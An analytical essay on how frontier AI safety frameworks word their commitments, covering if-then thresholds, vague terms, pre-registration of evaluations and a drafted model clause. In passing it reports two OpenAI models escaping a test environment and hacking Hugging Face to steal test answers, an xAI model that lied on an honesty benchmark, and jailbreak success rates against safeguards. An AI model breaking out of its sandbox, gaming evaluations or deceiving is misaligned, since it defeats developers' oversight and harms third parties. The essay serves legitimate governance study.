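# Proposals for Tighter Wording in Frontier AI Safety Commitments

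## What is a frontier safety framework, and why do people want its wording tightened?

A frontier safety framework is a policy in which a developer of highly capable, general-purpose AI models sets out how it will assess and limit catastrophic risks from those models. Anthropic's is called the Responsible Scaling Policy, OpenAI's the Preparedness Framework, and Google DeepMind's the Frontier Safety Framework. The risks they cover most often are that a model could help someone build a biological weapon or attack critical computer systems, or that it could automate AI research at the level of a human expert. A framework consists largely of commitments, meaning statements that the developer will, should or may do something. "May" gives the developer far more discretion than "will", and much of the argument about frameworks is over how much discretion developers should have.

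### The if-then form

Most frameworks rest on a conditional promise. Holden Karnofsky, who helped develop the idea, describes its general form in *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (Carnegie Endowment, 2024): if a model has capability X, the developer must have safeguards Y in place, and it will delay release or further development if they aren't ready.

In Karnofsky's worked example, the "if" is a model that could advise a malicious person well enough to give them a substantial chance, say above 10%, of making and releasing a catastrophic weapon. This person has a college education, perhaps $50,000 and six months, and no deep expertise. The "then" is that the developer may release the model only in ways that reliably prevent a determined user from getting such advice, and must keep the model's weights (its trained numerical parameters) where terrorists are highly unlikely to obtain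 them. A developer that cannot do both should not deploy such a model or even store it.

A complete commitment of this kind has a capability threshold, a test for whether the model has reached it, a set of safeguards, and a consequence if the safeguards are missing. The test is hard to write. The ideal experiment would give novices a laboratory and the model, ask them to make the weapon, and compare them with a control group that had no model, but nobody can run it. Developers mostly use substitutes, such as questions on chemistry and biology, which are much easier than building a weapon. A model that does badly on these questions would probably make a poor adviser, but someone has to judge whether a model that does well is dangerous.

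The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include OpenAI, Google and Meta, describes two thresholds that developers apply in sequence. The first marks a dangerous ability, and the second determines whether the developer can still deploy the model, or train it further, once safeguards are in place. Developers use softer language for the second threshold. OpenAI asks whether safeguards "sufficiently minimize the associated risk", and Amazon asks whether they "appropriately mitigate the risks".

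Not every framework has all the parts. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), from METR, a nonprofit that works on testing models for dangerous abilities, compared the twelve frameworks published at the time. All twelve describe safeguards for deployment and provide for their own revision. Nine set capability thresholds, nine give conditions for halting deployment, and eight give conditions for halting development.

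### From one policy to twelve

METR, then called ARC Evals, worked on the idea with several other parties in 2023, and Anthropic published the first policy on 19 September of that year. Anthropic's *Responsible Capability Scaling* says that perhaps the policy's most notable feature is a commitment to pause scaling or delay new models whenever the company's progress outruns its ability to follow its own safety procedures. A week after the policy came out, METR's *Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)* (2023) set out what a good policy should cover: the limits of safe capability, the protections in place, the evaluations that give early warning, the response if a model exceeds the limits, and accountability.

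People have worried about the wording of these documents since the first ones were written. On accountability, METR already asked that changes to a policy not happen "in a rushed or opaque way". METR also accepted that a developer might sometimes continue past its own limits if the developer judged the risk from less careful rivals to be unacceptably high and had exhausted other ways of preventing it. The developer would then have to tell its employees, its board and state authorities that it was invoking this exception and that its scaling was no longer safe.

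OpenAI published a first version of its framework in late 2023, and governments then turned the practice into an international pledge. On 21 May 2024, the opening day of a summit in Seoul, Britain and South Korea announced that sixteen companies had agreed to the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. According to the UK government's *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East* (2024), the signatories would release their thresholds before the next summit, in France in early 2025. The full text, archived in AGORA as *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), commits each company to set thresholds at which severe risks would be intolerable and to explain what it will do if it reaches them. Each company also agrees, "in the extreme", not to develop or deploy a model at all if it cannot keep the risks below its thresholds.

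That text includes a definition under which it "should be possible to assess whether thresholds have been breached", which is close to what critics now ask for. But it also uses the phrase "as appropriate" four times and lets the companies' approaches "evolve", as long as they give their reasons publicly.

Four more companies signed later. By December 2025, twelve developers had published frameworks: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Magic, Naver, Meta, G42, Cohere, Microsoft, Amazon, xAI and NVIDIA. METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, an index of these documents, listed six signatories that had published none, including Mistral AI and Zhipu AI. IBM had only summarized its existing practices, and Samsung had published a framework for AI that runs on devices.

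### A loose clause, taken apart

An invented but typical clause reads, "We may consider pausing where risk is severe and safeguards are not adequate." This wording leaves the choice to the developer at six points, though a casual reader would take it for a promise to stop.

The word "may" permits without requiring, and here it permits only considering a pause. The developer complies with the clause if it pauses, if it considers pausing and carries on, or if it never considers pausing at all. Real frameworks use similar wording. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025), a study from the research group SaferAI, found that most of the twelve developers used phrases such as "may consider" or "as appropriate" for significant actions like pausing. xAI wrote that it "may temporarily fully shut down the relevant system" if risks were "material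 and unjustifiable". Wording can also weaken between versions. Where xAI had written "would" in February 2025, it wrote "may" in August.

Developers also define key terms differently, or not at all. OpenAI counted harm as severe if it killed or gravely injured thousands of people or caused hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. xAI's threshold for misuse was more than one hundred deaths or over $1 billion in damage. Google DeepMind referred to "heightened risk of severe harm" without defining any part of the phrase. A developer that leaves "severe" undefined can therefore choose its meaning after the fact from a wide range, since the thresholds for damage alone differ by a factor of a hundred or more. "Adequate" is even vaguer. Stelling and colleagues found no developer with a measurable standard for its safeguards against misuse, such as a maximum success rate for attempts to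 trick a model into giving forbidden answers.

The clause also doesn't specify who decides, so in practice management does. OpenAI's 2025 framework made its leadership "responsible for all final decisions, including accepting residual risks". Anthropic gave the final decision to its chief executive and its Responsible Scaling Officer, the executive who oversees the policy.

The wording also mentions no evidence, whether a test, a score or a date, so the developer can decide which results count after seeing them. METR (2024) treats this as a dilemma. When a rough test raises an alarm, the sensible response is often to pause and build a better test. But a developer under intense pressure would have ample opportunity to build one that gives the answer it wants.

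The consequence, "pausing", could mean postponing a release, stopping a training run or withdrawing a model already in use, and it could last a week or a year. Even firm language can leave such gaps. Stelling and colleagues note that OpenAI committed to halt development at its highest capability threshold but did not address withdrawing a model that was already deployed. Under the sample clause, nothing happens if the developer fails to pause when it should, and the developer does not have to explain why to anyone.

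Finally, the developer can rewrite a commitment, even in the week before it would have applied. Revision is routine, and METR's *Published company policies* lists nine versions of Anthropic's policy since September 2023. When Anthropic made one of those revisions in May 2025, no external body could object to it or demand a justification, according to *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026).

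Developers have reasons for wanting this latitude. The science of testing for dangerous abilities is young, and Karnofsky, in the Carnegie Endowment paper, called early work on such commitments "experimenting and prototyping" and warned that many current tests could look ill-conceived within a year or two. Microsoft defends its qualitative thresholds as offering "important flexibility". This defence is fair for an internal planning document but weaker for one that outsiders use to hold a company to account. Frameworks are increasingly used that way, not least because laws in the European Union and California now refer to them. Stelling and colleagues judge that the current texts may suit internal iteration better than external accountability. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) calls the effectiveness of frameworks uncertain and notes that no standardized external audits of compliance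 exist.

### Six proposed remedies

Defining terms would fix vague verbs and adjectives. A developer would define "severe" by a checkable standard, such as the number of deaths or amount of damage, and would use "will" only for duties and "may" only for options.

Pre-registration is meant to close the gap in evidence. Before testing a model, the developer would record the test, the cutoff score and the decision rule, so that nobody could choose them after seeing the results. Researchers call these three together the operationalization of a threshold.

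Many frameworks allow exceptions, meaning departures from a commitment in a particular case. To address the lack of a judge, the proposal would require external sign-off, so that a person or body outside the company's management must approve an exception before it takes effect.

In an override, by contrast, the leadership goes ahead against what its own framework requires. The developer would then have to publicly disclose the override and give its reasons, so that ignoring a commitment would at least have a public consequence. METR's 2023 condition for continuing past the limits was an early version of a similar idea, though it named employees, the board and state authorities as the audience.

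Two remedies deal with the right to amend. A duty of notice would require the developer to announce every material change, meaning any edit that alters what a commitment requires, of whom, when, or with what consequence. The most complete form of notice is a redline, a copy of the new text with each edit marked. *Silent Revision* (Zhu, 2026) provides the main evidence that ordinary announcements fall short. In eight revisions that developers accompanied with some account of the changes, someone who read only that account would have missed 30% of the material changes entirely, or 64% if changes mentioned only in general terms are also counted. The other remedy is a sunset review, which sets a date by which the developer must re-examine a provision, after which the provision may lapse unless renewed. Supporters hope that developers would then revise provisions on a schedule rather than under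 the pressure of a launch.

Such proposals come mostly from outside the companies. Research institutes and academics, such as SaferAI and Zhu at the Oxford Internet Institute, compare the texts and recommend changes. Evaluators draft language. METR wrote its *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025) from the viewpoint of a hypothetical developer and put it in the public domain for anyone to copy. Watchdog groups apply pressure. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with large-scale risks from technology, grades companies in its *AI Safety Index* (2026), and the Midas Project logs edits to AI companies' policies, including unannounced ones.

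### Three senses of "bind"

People who say that a framework should bind its developer can mean quite different things by it.

People who ask for tighter wording may mean wording that lets an outsider tell whether the developer kept its promise. Sixteen companies made an earlier round of pledges to the White House. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025) found that, apart from one commitment on public reporting, those pledges gave the public no way to check what the companies had done. Its recommendations include clear wording and public verification.

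They may mean that breaking the promise harms the company. It could be fined, or its reputation could suffer, which matters if it is trying to recruit researchers or stay on good terms with regulators.

"Binding" may also mean that the developer cannot easily change the promise. An ordinary contract is binding in this sense because neither side can rewrite it alone, but a developer can generally rewrite its own framework. Anthropic did so in February 2026, when it dropped its commitment to pause unilaterally. It explained the change at length, but a duty to explain changes constrains a developer much less than being unable to make them.

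A commitment can be binding in one sense but not in others. Suppose a developer writes, "We will publish the results of every dangerous-capability test within thirty days of a model's release." Anyone could check whether the developer met the deadline, but missing it might have no consequences, and the developer could delete the sentence next month. If a legislature instead attached a heavy fine to the sample clause about pausing, no regulator could collect the fine, because a company cannot breach a statement that it "may consider" something. Penalties only work if someone can establish a breach, so a commitment has to be checkable first.

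Careful drafting helps most by making commitments easier to check. It can increase the consequences of a breach only indirectly, by making the breach visible to the employees, customers or officials who might impose them. It does least to prevent amendment, because a developer can write a strict procedure for changing its framework and then change the procedure, unless somebody else holds a veto. The people who promoted these commitments did not expect them to be enough. METR wrote in 2023 that voluntary commitments would be insufficient to contain the risks. When the UK government announced the Seoul agreement, the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio welcomed it but said that other regulatory measures would "obviously" have to accompany it.

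## How can a commitment be worded so that an outsider can tell whether it was kept?

In 2023 the British government proposed that developers define each danger threshold so specifically that "multiple observers with access to the same information would agree" on whether a model had met it. Pistillo (2025), in *Towards Frontier Safety Policies 'Plus'*, quotes this standard in an argument for tighter frameworks. The standard also suits whole commitments, which need wording with only one reading and observers who have the relevant facts. If a developer defines every term but doesn't publish its test scores, outsiders may still be unable to check whether it kept the commitment, so a checkable commitment usually needs a duty to publish too.

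### A clause with two readings

In February 2026 OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a model for writing software, and treated it as its first to reach the "High" level of danger in cybersecurity. The safeguards that OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) lists for this level include protection against misalignment (a model acting against its developer's intentions) "for large-scale internal deployment". The Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that OpenAI had gone ahead without this protection.

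OpenAI replied that the group had misread the clause. OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026), the safety report published with the model, called the clause's wording "ambiguous". OpenAI said it had meant to require the protection only when High cybersecurity ability occurs "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to carry out a long series of actions without human direction. It promised to make this more explicit in future versions.

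The words "in conjunction" appear in the table's risk column, where OpenAI explained that a model with both abilities might get around the company's technical controls. The entry in the safeguards column has no such condition. OpenAI can point out that the safeguards column is headed "risk-specific", so a reader might apply the condition from the corresponding risk. But elsewhere in the same document, OpenAI spelled out a rule for models that combine long-range autonomy with a High ability, so it could have written the condition here too. I think the text leaves little doubt that the critics' reading is more natural, though OpenAI's is not absurd.

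Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, wrote that the criterion "doesn't look ambiguous to me".

OpenAI's reading would also have been hard for an outsider to check. The company admitted that it had no robust test for long-range autonomy and relied on substitutes, such as a benchmark of command-line tasks, and on its own experts' judgment. The system card also reports that US government testers saw the model reach new results on difficult cybersecurity tasks after tens of hours of analysis. These results don't amount to an undirected attack, but they make a confident "no" harder to accept.

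No authority has publicly settled the matter, as far as the available reporting shows. California requires large developers to follow their published frameworks, but the state attorney general's office would neither confirm nor deny an investigation (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*). The dispute resumed in July, after two OpenAI models broke out of a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, another AI company, to steal the answers to a cybersecurity test. The models had reportedly worked on their own for days. Tyler Johnston, founder of the Midas Project, argued that they clearly had long-range autonomy and asked where the safeguards were (Nolan, 2026, *AI safety experts say OpenAI’s rogue models may mean the company has*). OpenAI promised a technical report once its review was complete.

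A few more words in the safeguards column would have prevented the argument over meaning. OpenAI could also have published its interpretation earlier, since outsiders have little reason to trust an interpretation that appears together with the release it is used to justify.

### What the proposals would define

*A Grading Rubric for AI Safety Frameworks* (Alaga, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024), from the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), proposes seven criteria on which outsiders can grade a framework from A to F: credibility, robustness, feasibility, compliance, empowerment, transparency and external scrutiny. It divides these into 21 indicators, most of which concern matters other than wording, such as whether the safety staff have enough money.

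Four indicators directly concern wording, three under transparency and one under compliance. The first transparency indicator, clarity, means that the language is understandable, precise, concise and consistent. Comprehensiveness means that the text leaves out nothing important, including the pass and fail criteria for tests, so that a third party could carry out the framework independently. Rationales are the developer's reasons for its choices. Ownership, the compliance indicator, concerns whether the text makes clear who is responsible for what. OpenAI's table would lose marks for clarity, since two informed readers interpreted its duties differently.

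Alaga and colleagues acknowledge that the rubric contains no sample commitments, that many of its seven criteria are hard to measure objectively, and that all seven count equally. A perfectly clear framework could still get an F for credibility if its safeguards would not work.

Campos, Papadatos and colleagues (2025), in *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework*, go further and specify which quantities a developer should write down. The first is a risk tolerance, the most risk the developer will accept, preferably stated as a probability and a severity per year. The US aviation regulator has used such a figure for decades, allowing less than one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours. Campos and colleagues would like regulators to set the tolerance for AI too, but say developers should publish their own until that happens.

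Nobody can measure a finished model's yearly risk directly, so the developer translates its risk tolerance into two things it can measure. A key risk indicator is a proxy for the danger, such as the model's score on a set of hacking tasks. A key control indicator is a proxy for the strength of the safeguards, such as how often users trick the model into giving forbidden help. If the model reaches a given score on the first, its safeguards must reach a given score on the second.

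The logic fits in one line. Let R(k, c) be the estimated yearly risk from a model with ability k and safeguards of strength c, and let T be the tolerance. The developer needs

R(k, c) ≤ T.

Risk rises with k and falls with c. Once the developer has fixed T and k, it must have at least the weakest safeguards that satisfy the inequality, and if it can't put those in place, it has to stop development. Few safeguards exist for the most serious risks, so in practice c is largely fixed and the developer has to limit k.

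In a fictional example from Campos and colleagues, a developer whose model scores 60% on Cybench, a benchmark of hacking tasks, must maintain a specified level of security to keep the chance of $500 million in damage below 1% a year. An outsider with the score and a security audit could check compliance without estimating any risk. The weak point is the risk estimate used to set these thresholds. Campos and colleagues concede that linking abilities to risks in numbers remains difficult, so a developer could comply fully with such a clause even if the estimate behind it was badly wrong. Stelling and colleagues used the scheme to grade frameworks, with separate marks for describing safeguard thresholds in words and for stating them as figures.

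Pistillo, of Apollo Research, would have standards bodies write the definitions instead of each company. These bodies would list "precursory capabilities", smaller skills that a model needs before it can have a dangerous ability. For instance, a model could hardly scheme against its developers if it could not tell when they were testing it. Developers would adopt the list by reference. If a model plausibly had one of the listed skills, its developer would have to contain the model or present a safety case, a structured argument from evidence that the system is unlikely to cause a catastrophe in a particular setting.

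Shared definitions would let outsiders compare companies and would stop any one company from quietly redefining a term. Pistillo also gives the main objection, that experts understand these abilities too poorly to list their parts and that an international standard typically takes about three years. He proposes starting with whatever experts already agree on, through a body such as the Frontier Model Forum. The delay is still a strong argument against formal standards, since OpenAI's framework was only fifteen months old when the company's models hacked Hugging Face. Pistillo cites an estimate that companies have less than a 20% chance of producing safety cases that give high assurance, so he would phase safety cases in.

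None of these proposals is a finished text. METR's example framework comes closer, but METR wrote it mainly to show how a company might meet the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI and, later, California's law. METR states that it does not consider the text state of the art or believe that it reduces risks to acceptable levels. It also leaves some passages blank for the developer to fill in. The framework is therefore a useful source of phrasing but a poor standard for judging developers.

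Its best wording is about when to test. The developer runs lighter tests at each doubling of effective compute (the computation used in training, adjusted for better methods) and before it gives the model new tools. It repeats the full assessment of its most capable model at least every six months, with three numbered exceptions. Google's framework is looser and calls for new evaluations when an update brings "meaningful new capabilities or a material increase in performance". In February 2026 Google updated a reasoning mode of its Gemini 3 model, which then scored 84.6% on a reasoning benchmark where Gemini 3 Pro had scored 31.1%. Gallagher reports in the Midas Project's *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments* that Google first said the existing evaluations applied and later said it had run additional ones. An outsider can establish a doubling of compute much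 more easily than a "material" increase, if the developer discloses its compute.

### The sample clause, rewritten

The invented clause read, "We may consider pausing where risk is severe and safeguards are not adequate."

A developer could replace a promise to consider a pause with "We will stop training the model and will not release it where risk is severe and safeguards are not adequate." Considering a pause would no longer count as compliance. The developer would give up its discretion, even in cases where stopping would be a mistake, and any later dispute would be about whether the risk was "severe" and the safeguards "adequate."

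Under OpenAI's framework, the company will "halt further development" of a model that reaches the "Critical" level of cybersecurity capability until it has specified suitable safeguards. That commitment is firm, but after the Hugging Face attack nobody outside the company could establish whether the level applied. A model reaches it if it can find and exploit unknown flaws "of all severity levels" in many well-defended systems, and Johnston thought it unclear whether the flaws used in the attack would qualify. A model also reaches it if it can devise and execute novel attacks on hardened targets given only a high-level goal, but "novel" and "hardened" are open to dispute. OpenAI did not answer Nolan's questions about whether its models had met the standard.

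The obvious way to define a "severe" danger is by deaths or damage. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* counts casualties in the thousands, but its *Frontier Governance Framework*, which the company wrote to meet legal requirements, covers risks that include those of more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in losses. Each figure is clear, but a reader has to know which document applies.

A death toll is also no use for deciding, before a release, whether to stop. The clause needs to name an ability that someone can observe. In METR's August 2025 draft, that ability is solving, with 50% reliability, hacking challenges that would take a median human expert eight hours. An outsider with the results could apply this, although turning it into a sound test would take further work.

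The drawback of a precise term is that it may set the wrong test. Eight hours may be too many or too few, and solving challenges may not reliably predict the ability to carry out real attacks. A number can also be ambiguous. In version 3.0 of its policy, Anthropic set a threshold for AI that could "compress two years of 2018 – 2024 AI progress into a single year". Readers noticed that this could mean doubling the overall rate at which AI capabilities improve, or doubling researchers' productivity. If half of all progress came from researchers and half from growing computing power, doubling the researchers' output would speed up progress by only 50%.

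In version 3.1, five weeks later, Anthropic (2026) specified that it meant the overall rate of progress, and said that the edit did not significantly change the substance. Under the assumption above, this threshold is harder to reach, so the choice of reading could decide when safeguards are due. Google DeepMind instead dropped the figure "2x" from its own threshold for AI research. This avoids the risk of getting the figure wrong, but an outsider who knew exactly how much AI had sped up research would no longer know whether that was enough. Anthropic's remedy is better, because the wording was specific enough for readers to find the fault and the company published its interpretation before a dispute over a particular model had arisen.

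A commitment to "adequate" safeguards also needs a figure. If that figure is a limit on successful attacks, the drafter has to say whether it applies to tries or to requests. When the UK's AI Security Institute tested the safeguards of GPT-5.3-Codex, it found a method that succeeded on 77.8% of a set of forbidden requests within 200 tries. If every request were equally hard and every try independent, about 0.75% of tries would succeed, since 1 − (1 − 0.0075)^200 ≈ 0.78. The same safeguards would then meet a limit of 1% of tries but fail a limit of 1% of requests. Attackers can usually try again, so the limit should apply to requests.

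The clause should name one executive who determines, in writing, whether the model has crossed the threshold and whether the safeguards meet the standard. Outsiders then know whose decision to look for, and nobody inside can assume that a colleague is handling it. But one person is easier to pressure than a committee, and the executive is not independent of the company. Campos and colleagues would make a manager responsible for each risk and have a separate executive advise on it and challenge the manager's decision.

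If a commitment has no deadline, a developer can postpone an unwelcome decision until after the launch. A deadline makes even small failures visible. In 2024, Anthropic reported that it had finished a round of evaluations three days after its three-month interval ended. Staff had used the extra days to improve their methods, and Anthropic then extended the interval to six months to avoid rushed work. A short deadline can make tests worse, and a developer that misses one may lengthen it.

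If the executive misses the deadline, the developer should have to treat the model as dangerous and its safeguards as insufficient. A missed deadline would then count against release. This rule would delay the release of some harmless models. OpenAI already accepts part of this drawback, since it treated GPT-5.3-Codex as High in cybersecurity without definitive evidence because it could not rule that level out.

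### Following the letter, and missing the danger

A developer can follow the wording of a commitment and still defeat its purpose. xAI's framework of August 2025 barred the deployment of any model that lied more than 50% of the time on MASK, an honesty benchmark. A week later, according to Gallagher, xAI released a coding model that lied 71.9% of the time and argued that the limit did not apply to coding models. It later released another model that scored 49%. Gallagher's account does not establish that xAI tuned this model to the cutoff, but a model that lies 49% of the time is hardly safer than one that lies 51% of the time.

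Because the limit was a number, anyone could see that the coding model exceeded it and judge xAI's excuse. That would have been impossible if the framework had only promised "adequate honesty". Stating which models the rule covers would remove the excuse. The usual remedy for the narrow pass is to back the specific rule with a general duty, so that a good score doesn't excuse a developer that has other evidence of danger.

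A general duty also helps with dangers the drafters did not foresee. The rewritten clause covers hacking but would still permit the release of a model that could help design a virus. A longer list could include that danger but would still miss others. METR's draft addresses this by naming four risks that the developer must always assess and including a process for adding more.

With these additions, and with figures chosen only for illustration, the clause might read:

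> If any model succeeds in at least half of its attempts at hacking tasks that take a median human expert eight hours, we will stop training it, will not release it, and will withdraw it if it is already in use, until its safeguards meet our standard. The safeguards meet the standard when outside testers, given 200 tries at each forbidden request, get help with no more than 1% of the requests. Within 14 days after testing ends, the Chief Safety Officer will decide in writing whether the model has crossed this threshold and whether its safeguards meet the standard. We will publish the decision and the scores within a further 14 days. If the officer misses the deadline, we will act as if the model had crossed the threshold and its safeguards had failed. This threshold is one example of severe risk. We will also stop if we have good reason to believe that a model could contribute to more than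 1,000 deaths by any other route. We will publish any interpretation of this clause before we rely on it.

The original had 13 words and this version has well over 150, which conflicts with GovAI's preference for concise language. The new version's last paragraph is the hardest to check, because reasonable people will disagree about what counts as "good reason". This is acceptable as long as the general duty can only add to the specific rule. If the developer could also use its general judgment to set aside a failed test, the clause would be as loose as the one it replaced.

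## Can a developer fix its danger thresholds as tests before it runs them?

A developer might promise to stop training any model that succeeds in half of its attempts at eight-hour hacking tasks. Even with that number fixed, the developer still chooses the tasks, how much effort to put into getting the model to perform well, and whether partial successes count. Pre-registration would require the developer to make these choices before seeing any results, as medical researchers have increasingly done since about 2000. Anthropic specified evaluations in advance under its first policy but dropped the practice in October 2024, and its reasons are still the best case against pre-registration.

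### What the record would contain

The record starts with the test tasks, or a pool of tasks and a method for drawing from it. In 2024 Anthropic admitted that it had replaced the placeholder tasks its policy specified for testing autonomy, and that on one reading it should have updated the policy too. It believed the new tasks were a stronger test, and that may well be true. But outsiders can't tell whether a developer is improving a test or dropping one its model would fail, unless the developer puts the new tasks on record before using them.

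The record would also cover elicitation, meaning testers' efforts to draw out what the model can do. A model that fails in one plain attempt may succeed if testers ask it to reason step by step, or let it try many times and keep the best answer. Some of Anthropic's evaluations in 2024 lacked such basic techniques, though the company thought it had probably not underestimated its models badly. The record would state the number of attempts, the tools, the computing budget and whether testers used a version of the model without its trained refusals.

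Scoring rules define what counts as success, who grades the attempts and how to treat missing data. METR (2026) found that Anthropic had counted a missing answer as a "no" when it summarized a staff survey in its February 2026 Risk Report. The survey was small, so one answer mattered. A rule for missing answers, written before the survey went out, would have settled how to count it.

The developer then records the cutoff, how it will treat uncertain results and the name of the person who will decide. Under Anthropic's current *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the Responsible Scaling Officer makes "judgment calls on policy interpretation and application". If the rule were registered beforehand, that officer would mainly have to determine whether the testers had followed the plan, a much narrower question than whether a model is dangerous.

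### One trial and two verdicts

Frameworks rarely specify what to do with an uncertain result, although this can matter more than the threshold. Suppose a developer wants to know whether its model helps novices with a laboratory task that is a step towards a weapon. Its threshold is a gap of 20 percentage points between the completion rates of people with and without the model. It randomly assigns 80 people to two groups of 40. Without the model, 8 people complete the task (20%). With it, 14 do (35%), a gap of 15 percentage points.

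In a trial this small, chance alone could move the gap a long way. The standard error is

√(0.20 × 0.80 / 40 + 0.35 × 0.65 / 40) ≈ 0.098,

or about 10 points. The 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors on each side of the estimate, from about −4 to +34. The trial is therefore compatible with a model that gives no help and with one that far exceeds the threshold.

If a test gives an estimate of 15 with an upper bound of at least 20, the model has not crossed the threshold under the rule "crossed if the estimate exceeds 20", but it has under the rule "crossed unless the upper bound is below 20". A developer that chooses its rule after seeing the estimate is in effect choosing the result.

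Both rules sometimes give the wrong result. With 40 people per group and a 20% success rate without the model, the first rule would, a little over a third of the time, clear a model whose true effect was 25 percentage points. The second would count a model with no effect as crossing the threshold nearly four times in ten. Which rule is better depends on how the harm from a missed danger compares with the harm from a needless delay, and the developer can weigh that before it recruits participants.

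A larger trial reduces both kinds of mistake, but it has to be much larger. If the measured gap stayed at 15 points, the upper bound would fall below 20 only with about 600 people per group. The estimate would vary from trial to trial, though, so for an 80% chance of ruling out the 20-point threshold when the true gap is 15, the developer would need roughly 1,200 people per group.

The choice of rule also affects the developer's incentive to reduce uncertainty. Under the first rule, a developer has little reason to run a bigger trial once a small one has come out under 20. The second rule counts uncertainty against release, which gives the developer a reason to gather better evidence.

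### Lodging the record without publishing the tasks

A developer can't publish its test plan in full if the tasks describe steps towards a weapon. Publishing the tasks could also spoil the test, because later models might train on them.

One solution is a sealed deposit, in which the developer gives the whole record to a third party, such as an independent evaluator or a government institute. The third party notes the date, can object immediately if the plan is too vague to constrain anyone, and compares the plan with the results after the tests. Anthropic's policy already provides for some outside reviewers to receive its Risk Reports with almost no redactions. A deposit would use the same kind of confidentiality but start before the tests.

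The other solution needs no trusted party at the start. A cryptographic hash function turns a file of any length into a short string of characters. The same file always gives the same string, and changing even a comma changes the string. If the function is sound, it is impractical to recover the file from the string or to make a second file that gives the same string. The developer publishes the string before testing and later shows the file to a reviewer, who recomputes the string and checks that it matches.

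The developer should add random characters to the file before hashing it. Otherwise, outsiders could guess likely versions ("cutoff 20", "cutoff 25") and check each guess against the published string. The developer should also hash the tasks and the decision rule separately, so that it can publish the rule while keeping the tasks secret.

A hash shows only that a file existed on a certain date. The developer could hash five plans with five cutoffs and later reveal only the one its model passed. A public list with one numbered entry per model and threshold would prevent this. The developer could also run the test first and hash the plan afterwards, which someone could catch only by inspecting the test logs. Depositing the plan with a competent third party is therefore stronger, and publishing a hash as well takes little effort and stops either side from altering the record.

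### Declaring the assumptions behind a test

A test can be bad even if the developer registers every detail of it. In the trial above, the 15-point gap means little if the laboratory task is unrelated to making a weapon.

*Declare and Justify* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024), a paper from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argues that regulators should require developers to identify the main assumptions behind their evaluations and justify them as part of the case for safety. Examples include the assumptions that the developer has thought of the important ways its model could cause harm (comprehensive threat modelling), that the test is a good stand-in for the real danger (proxy task validity), and that elicitation was adequate. The paper applies the same demand to forecasts about future models.

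For the trial with 80 people, the developer would have to explain why the task is a real obstacle to making a weapon and why an attacker couldn't avoid it by taking an easier route. It would also have to explain why the volunteers resemble likely attackers and why an attacker couldn't get more out of the model than the volunteers did.

Barnett and Thiergart say that many such assumptions cannot currently be well justified. They also say that regulation based on evaluations should halt development if the evaluations reveal unacceptable danger or if the assumptions are inadequately justified. Regulation that acted on both claims would probably stop much frontier development now. A reader who finds this too drastic can still accept a weaker rule, namely that a test with unjustified assumptions doesn't count as evidence of safety.

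A later proposal, *Validity, Reliability, and Transparency in Artificial Intelligence Regulation* (2026), calls for a "Validity Case", in which assessors ask whether the target is clearly defined, whether the measurements support the claim and which assumptions rule out other readings of the data. How much evidence they require depends partly on how severe an error would be and whether anyone could reverse it. The proposal accepts that people may sometimes act before they have established a single explanation, and it warns that filling in a documentation checklist proves nothing about whether the evidence supports the claim. A developer could lodge these justifications on the same day as the test, since it could otherwise write them to suit the result.

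### What registration did for medicine

Medicine has the longest experience with registration. Robert Kaplan and Veronica Irvin's 2015 paper, *Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased over Time*, reviewed 55 large trials of drugs and dietary supplements for cardiovascular disease, all funded by the US National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute. Of the 30 trials published before 2000, 17 (57%) found a significant benefit on the main outcome, compared with 2 of the 25 (8%) published later.

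The United States opened its public registry, ClinicalTrials.gov, in 2000, and researchers on these trials began to declare their main outcome in advance. Kaplan and Irvin found that neither industry sponsorship nor the use of placebos explained the drop in positive results. About half of the later trials showed a significant benefit on a cardiovascular measure other than the main outcome. Without registration, the researchers could have presented that measure as the main result.

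This is still a before-and-after comparison of 55 trials. Ordinary care for heart patients also improved over the period, which left new treatments less room to show a benefit. The drop is so large that registration probably contributed, but the study can't show how much.

The COMPare project, led by Ben Goldacre at Oxford, tested whether researchers stick to what they register. For six weeks in late 2015, the team checked all 67 trials published in five leading medical journals against their registry entries or protocols. On average, the trials correctly reported 76% of their planned primary outcomes and 55% of their secondary ones, and each added about five outcomes without saying they were new. The team judged that 58 of the 67 needed a correction and wrote to the journals, which published 23 of the letters.

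Registration didn't stop researchers from switching outcomes, even in journals with policies against the practice, but it let a small team of outsiders catch them. An AI developer that registered its plans would need a similar checker, preferably one that could publish its findings without relying on the developer's goodwill.

A drug company also usually hopes that its trial will find an effect, while an AI developer usually hopes that its test won't. Researchers conventionally assume that there is no effect until the data show one. That makes the drug company's task demanding, but it lets an AI developer get the null result it wants from a small or careless test. Medical researchers face a similar problem when they try to show that a new drug is no worse than an old one. In these "noninferiority" trials, they set a margin beforehand and must show that the whole confidence interval lies on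 the right side of it. The rule "crossed unless the upper bound is below 20" works the same way.

### Anthropic's threshold for automated research

Anthropic's threshold for AI that can automate AI research shows how hard it is to apply a threshold without a fixed test. On 10 February 2026, the company determined that its model Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the threshold it then called AI R&D-4, roughly the ability to fully automate the work of an entry-level AI researcher. Anthropic acknowledged that it was getting harder to confidently rule out that a model had crossed the threshold, and that doing so required assessments that were "more subjective than we would like". If the model had crossed it, Anthropic would have had to make a case that it had mitigated the risks from a model pursuing misaligned goals. It published a report on the model's potential for sabotage anyway, as it had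 promised when it launched an earlier model.

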